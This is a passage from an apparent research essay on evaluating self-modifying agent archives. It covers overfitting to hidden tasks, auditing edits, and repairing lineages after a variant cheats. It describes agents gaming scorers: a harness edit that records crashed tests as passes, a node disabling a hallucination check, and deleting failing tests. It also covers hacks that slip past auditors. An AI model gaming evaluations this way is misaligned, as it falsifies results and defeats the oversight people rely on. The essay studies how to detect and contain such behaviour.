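| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 58% |

The best of 1,000 variants appears to have improved by 16 points, but it would average 50% again on new tasks. This false gain occurs without anyone cheating or seeing a test. Using four times as many tasks halves it.

Scores may vary less from run to run than they would if agents had a 50% chance of solving each task, because agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In Evo-Bench, three versions with identical code scored within 2.2 points of each other on 160 tasks. With a 50% chance on each task, the typical spread would be nearly 7 points.

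An agent's descendants inherit edits that happen to suit the hidden tasks, but not luck in a single run. An archive can accumulate such edits even if the model writing them never sees the tasks.

How quickly this happens in practice is uncertain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for training, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The evolved harnesses did no better than the original in the final test, with differences between −1.4 and +1.2 points. But one lucky success on the 10 tasks used for choosing would raise a harness's score by 10 points, so the choice would have been unreliable even the first time those tasks were used.

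Hambardzumyan and colleagues are more optimistic, attributing much of the apparent overfitting in earlier research systems to noisy evaluation rather than to agents memorising the data. Their system, AIRA2, uses the same data split for every candidate, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. Its results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, although holding out the last two portions left its programs with a fifth less data to train on.

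### What fresh tasks cost

Designers can replace the hidden tasks before they stop being a reliable test. Zhu and colleagues use a new set in each round to confirm suspected shortcuts, and reserve another set for a single final test. *VERSE* draws its test tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of programming problems with monthly releases. The March 2026 release had 108 usable tasks and the July release had 107.

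At March's rate, new tasks are released fast enough for an occasional check but not for constant replacement. Giving each of 80 variants 60 tasks that no other variant had seen would take 4,800 tasks, or about 44 months of releases. Changing the 60-task set after every 10 variants would take 480 tasks, or four to five months of releases.

Scores from different task sets aren't comparable, so an archived variant might become a parent just because its tasks were easier. Retesting every stored variant whenever the task set changes would prevent this. If half of the 80 variants entered the archive, retesting at each of the seven changes would take about 8,400 extra test runs, compared with 4,800 for testing each variant once.

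A method that needs fewer runs is to retest only the first agent on each new task set and compare variants by how much they improve on its score. This takes 60 extra runs per change, or 420 in total, but chance variation in the first agent's score affects every comparison. Also retesting a few of the variants most likely to become parents would make the comparisons more reliable and help expose variants whose scores had depended on the old tasks.

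## What should the archive do with a variant that cheated?

An archive should usually keep a variant that cheated but stop using it as a parent for new variants until somebody has removed the hack and scored it again. Deleting the variant and all its descendants is simpler, but it loses any real improvements they contain.

Suppose an archive holds eight variants, each tested on 60 tasks. The scorer accepts, without checking, a results file that the variant's own harness writes. An edit in variant 4 makes the harness write "passed" to this file whenever a test crashes. Variants 5 and 7 inherited the edit. Variant 6 is also a child of variant 4, but its own edit rewrote that part of the code and removed the hack.

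The table gives the recorded scores, the true scores, and each variant's chance of becoming the next parent under the DGM's formula.

| Variant | Parent | Has the hack | Recorded score | True score | Chance with recorded scores | Chance with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
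| 4 | 2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.55 | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 4 | No | 0.45 | 0.45 | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| 7 | 5 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 33.6% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 3 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18.2% | 24.5% |

The hack hides which edits helped. Variant 6 seems much worse than its parent but is slightly better. Variant 7 seems to be the best agent, but its edit made more tests crash, and the hack counted each crash as a pass.

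### Five ways to respond

If the archive does nothing, there is a 58.5% chance that the next parent will be one of the three hacked variants. The real improvement in variant 5 stays available, but most of that variant's descendants will probably inherit the hack too.

Lowering a cheating variant's score does little unless its descendants' scores are corrected too. Correcting variant 4 alone reduces the hacked share from 58.5% to 56.0%, because variants 5 and 7 keep their false scores. A fixed penalty may also be too small to matter, because the DGM's formula gives similar weights to all high scores.

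*Frontis-MA1* used a fixed penalty in its training run, giving a reward of −0.5 to any program flagged by its hack checker, OpenAI's o3-mini. Other rewards ranged from 0 to 1, so a detected hack scored lower than an honest failure. This makes sense in training, where the reward changes the model and should make it less likely to write such code again. In an archive, a penalty changes only how often one variant is selected, and the model that writes the edits can produce the same hack again. A score of −0.5 would also give a DGM variant almost no selection weight, effectively barring it from being a parent.

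Barring only variant 4 makes matters slightly worse, because variants 5 and 7 then have one fewer competitor and their combined chance of being selected rises from 49.6% to 54.4%. Barring all three hacked variants stops the hack from spreading, but it also removes variant 5, which has the best true score, from the search. A ban is easy to lift, so it works well as a temporary quarantine.

Removing variant 4's whole clade would also delete variant 6, which no longer has the hack, and would lower the best remaining true score from 0.55 to 0.50. The loss can be greater in archives that combine features from several lineages. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the best harness for each kind of failure and each part of the harness that an edit changes. On most of the paper's benchmarks, the final harness combined mechanisms from more than one of these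 niches. A deleted clade could contain the only copy of such a mechanism. Clade removal is still reasonable if nobody can work out which edits are bad, or if the hack is dangerous enough to justify the loss.

The remaining option is to remove the edit that introduced the cheat from every variant that has it, then score those variants again. This keeps the improvement in variant 5 and corrects that variant's score. It takes more work and sometimes fails, because later code may depend on the removed lines. If variant 7 no longer ran without them, the archive could bar variant 7 and still breed from variant 5.

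### Repairing the tree

A late repair depends on records the host made when each variant was created. These should include the variant's parent, the exact edit, what the editing model had read, the result on each task, and the scorer version. Wang and colleagues had no parent links to follow for ADAS, so nobody could use its public records for this kind of repair.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a note to each edit that states which failure the edit should fix, which part of the harness it changes, what effect the model expects and what might go wrong. The model writes this note itself, so the note can help a researcher find an edit but can't prove that the edit is honest.

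With these records, the repair could go as follows:

1. Pause selection and repair the scorer. In the example, the host now runs the tests itself and ignores the variant's results file. Give the repaired scorer a new version number so that nobody compares old scores with new ones.
2. Find the edit. Rescore the suspicious variant and its ancestors until the old and new scores agree. Variants 7, 5 and 4 all lose at least 0.15, while variant 2 loses nothing, so the hack arrived in the edit that produced variant 4. Undoing parts of that edit one at a time identifies the guilty lines.
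3. Trace every descendant that still has those lines. The parent links point to variants 5, 6 and 7, and reading their code clears variant 6. Search the other lineages as well, because the model may have invented the same hack twice.
4. Remove the lines from a copy of each hacked variant and test the copies on the repaired scorer. Keep the originals as evidence, but bar them from being parents.
5. Recompute the selection weights. Each copy should keep the original's child count. Otherwise the DGM's novelty bonus would double the weight of variant 5 just because its copy is new.

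If the copies get the true scores in the table, the repaired variants have a combined 44.1% chance of supplying the next parent. The crashed tasks also become available again as problems to fix.

In a long lineage, step 2 goes faster if the researcher checks the middle generation first and then halves the remaining stretch each time. Eighty generations then take about seven checks, provided the hack stayed in the lineage once it appeared.

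Step 3 is harder if later edits rewrote the hack in different code. *Frontis-MA1* describes a method that could help. A language model reads a chain of program versions, their edits and their test results, and judges whether the specific technique introduced at each step survives in the final program, even if the code has changed. The team used this method to choose training examples, so its accuracy at tracing hacks is unknown.

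The repair must also correct any score that depends on the hacked variants. The HGM, for instance, scores a variant by the test results of its whole clade. Variant 2 never cheated, but the correction lowers its clade's record from 174 passes in 300 tests to 138.

A lower score on retesting doesn't prove that a variant cheated. When Luo and colleagues ran the DGM on a set of programming problems, its best variant scored 0.733 on 15 tasks and 0.533 when they tested it again. They attribute the first score to luck. Repeated tests reduce this problem but require more task runs. Testing the three repaired copies three times each would take 540, compared with 480 for the original tests of all eight variants.

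If it isn't clear whether an edit is a hack, a researcher can test the variant with and without it. Yu and colleagues propose this measure for edits that might fit only the search tasks:

gap = gain on the search tasks − gain on the hidden tasks.

A real improvement should help on both sets, so its gap should be close to zero. This measure would miss the hack in variant 4, which turns crashes into passes on any task as long as the scorer has the flaw. Comparing scores from the old scorer and the repaired one is more informative for that kind of hack.

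Repairing the scorer would stop the hack from raising the score, but if the hack stayed in the code, descendants would go on inheriting it. It could raise scores again if a later version of the scorer had the same flaw. It could also mislead people who use the agent outside the archive, since its harness would still report crashed tests as passes.

### Inspecting variants before they breed

A hack is much easier to deal with before it has descendants. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that inspects every candidate for this reason. Vesper evolves programs for a task, not its own agents. After the scorer has run, a second agent reads each new program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Flagged programs can't become parents.

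The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Without inspection, the stronger of the two models produced programs with recorded scores above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the uninspected runs before comparing those runs with the inspected ones. Each result in the table comes from two runs.

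| Model writing the programs | Could look up past trials | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the search with the stronger model, but their figures show a tie in one condition and a lower score with inspection in the other. Without access to past trials, the stronger model wrote 338 programs per run with inspection and 452 without it, because inspection used part of a fixed budget. The task also left little room to improve, since every search without inspection had already passed the best human result. Inspection might help more on a problem where nobody knows which scores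 are impossible.

The false scores did surprisingly little damage. Vesper divides its programs into five groups of at most five, and 70% of the time it picks a parent from the top fifth by score. In a full group, the top fifth is a single program, so a hack scoring 10 billion should have been picked as the parent most of the time. The search may have found its best legitimate program before the hack appeared, or in another group.

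The flag rates are also hard to interpret because Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the inspector was right. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so in half of the conditions it judged programs written by the same model, and it flagged none of them. It may miss hacks by its own model, but that model's uninspected runs produced no impossible scores either, so the model probably avoided the crudest hacks. The paper's conclusion that more capable models hack more often is based on two models and one task.

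### Testing edits before keeping them

Some systems test whether an edit's gain is real before they store it. HarnessBank compares each new harness with its parent on the same tasks and computes

z = average gain / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the gains across the n tasks. A harness can enter the archive only if z is at least 1.96, which would rarely happen by luck. The system also checks that the new code actually ran during the test.

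When Luo and colleagues removed the significance test on one benchmark, two useless changes entered the archive and became parents, including one that had never run. The final harness was no worse, but the search wasted effort on these variants and ran to its limit of 20 rounds. With the test in place, it stopped after 10.

This test is designed to reject lucky gains, but a reliable hack can pass it easily. A hack that turns 10 of 50 tasks from failures into passes, and changes nothing else, has a z-score of 3.5. HarnessBank's own gain of 5.1 percentage points on 26 hidden SWE-bench tasks had a z-score of only 0.78. A strict significance test on a small set of tasks can therefore reject modest improvements while accepting hacks.

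Self-Harness keeps an edit only if it improves results on the visible or hidden tasks and worsens neither. The system logs rejected edits but doesn't add them to the current harness. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the final harness did better on both sets of tasks. These gains don't show that the rule keeps out hacks, because a hack that works on both sets would pass. *Self-Harness* acknowledges that riskier changes would need stronger checks.

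The agents in Yu and colleagues' system come with tests of their own code, and an agent could get past a failing test by deleting it. The system therefore verifies that every named check in the parent's tests still exists in the child's. If any check is missing, the child gets one chance to repair itself, and if that fails, the system rejects it and restores the parent. A similar rule requiring the hallucination markers to stay in place would have stopped node 114.

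### What false flags cost

The auditor that Wang and colleagues used on real runs wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits in its test. These errors add up over a lineage, as they do over the edits in a single change. If each generation made one edit and errors were independent, an archive that automatically removed every flagged clade would lose 47.8% of its clean ten-generation lineages and 72.8% of its clean twenty-generation ones to false flags. It would lose much of the diversity it exists to preserve.

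False flags do less damage if the auditor inspects each variant before it produces children. Each false flag then removes only one child, and the program can draw another parent. About one honest child in 16 is lost this way. A false flag on an old ancestor removes far more if the archive deletes all its descendants.

If tampering is rare, most of the auditor's flags may be false. Suppose one edit in 20 is tampering, and the auditor finds 74.9% of those edits, as it did in the test. Only about 38% of its flags would be correct. A more aggressive auditor would be worse for this purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that found 83.4% of the planted tampering but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits. Over three generations, that model would flag 99% of clean lineages.

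If two auditors' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce the false-flag rate to 0.4%, and only 3.9% of clean ten-generation lineages would have a flag. But the pair would find only 56% of the tampering. It seems better to let one flag trigger a temporary ban, then decide whether to keep the variant by removing the edit and rescoring.

An auditor is especially likely to mistake some useful edits for cheating. Yu and colleagues give the example of a tool that builds the agent's program and attacks it to test its security. The tool depends on the benchmark's software, so it can look like a benchmark-specific trick, but checking code by running it is useful anywhere. They call this the decisive mechanism in their best harness, and an auditor that rejected it would do more harm than good.

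### Does filtering favour hacks that the auditor misses?

Filtering changes which hacks survive, even if no agent tries to evade it. Suppose an archive produces 100 hacks, 80 crude and 20 subtle, and an auditor catches 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Of the 24 that survive, 16 are subtle, so the subtle share rises from a fifth to two thirds.

The archive still has far fewer hacks than before, so the filter is worth having unless the subtle hacks it misses do much more damage. But variants with those hacks can produce descendants, and an auditor that reads only new edits won't check an inherited hack again. Occasional audits of a variant's whole code would provide another chance to catch such hacks.

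The pressure to evade the auditor is stronger when the auditor's verdict also trains the model, as in *Frontis-MA1*. The penalty should teach the model to stop hacking, but it could also teach it to write hacks that the auditor, o3-mini, doesn't recognise. In an archive with a frozen model, evasion can come only from edits to the harness or from verdicts the model reads in its prompt.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an archive of self-modifying agents. Researchers could measure it by having a second auditor check a random sample of variants and keeping its verdicts out of selection. If the second auditor found more and more hacks among variants the main auditor had approved, the filter would be becoming less effective. The second auditor should come from a different model family, because a model may approve the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

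Yu and colleagues also withhold the logs of the failed tasks from their auditor, which receives only the edit and a short diagnosis of the problem. They argue that once an auditor has read about a real failure, any edit that addresses it can seem justified. They have designed a test of this auditor with planted edits, including harmless ones that look suspicious, but report no detection rates.

### Should later agents read about the cheating?

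Past results help agents avoid repeating failed ideas, but a detailed record of a hack also shows them how to carry it out. Vaid found that agents often copied a teammate's cheat even when the record showed that an audit had penalised it.

The Vesper results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The share of flagged programs rose from 7.8% to 16.6% when the stronger model could look up earlier programs and their scores. With only two runs per condition, this could be chance. Vesper is supposed to store only programs that pass inspection, so the extra hacks may have come from stored hacks that the inspector missed, or may have had nothing to do with the stored programs.

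Hiding everything can also waste a round of tests, because a model that doesn't know about a repair may propose the same hack again. A reasonable compromise is to give the full logs to researchers and auditors, and a short factual notice to the editing agent. In the example, the notice could state that the host runs all tests and counts crashes as failures. The agent would then know what the scorer requires without learning how variant 4 got around it.

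The repair should also replace the old task logs with new ones from the repaired scorer, because a false log could still influence the next edit after the hack is removed from the code. The same applies to notes in an agent's memory.

### Can safety have its own score?

Another idea is to score safety separately, so that a variant can't make up for cheating by solving more tasks. Yu and colleagues do this for security. Their system stores several harnesses, each for a different balance between working code and secure code, and compares candidates by

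g = maxⱼ λⱼ |zⱼ − fⱼ|.

Here fⱼ is the candidate's score on goal j, zⱼ is the best score on that goal so far, and λⱼ is the goal's weight. A lower g is better. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the best score on each goal is 0.75. A harness that scores 0.75 for working code and 0.55 for security has a g of 0.10, and only better security can reduce it.

This prevents a bad trade between the goals, but the security score can still be wrong. If a hack raised the best recorded security score to 1.0, the same harness's g would change to 0.225. A repair would therefore have to correct the best recorded scores as well as the hacked variant's own.

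An agent can also game a safety score directly, as node 114 did by disabling the hallucination check. If an archive rewarded variants for having few flags, a variant could gain the same advantage through an edit that hid evidence from the auditor.

A variant can also do well on safety by writing code that does less, since code that does very little can be hard to attack. When Yu and colleagues selected for security alone, the share of tasks with secure code rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share with code that was both secure and working stayed at 46.7%. Counting a task as a success only if the code is both secure and working removes this loophole, but it doesn't help against a false result on the security test. One variant in the same study got a perfect score on both goals with insecure code because of such a false result.
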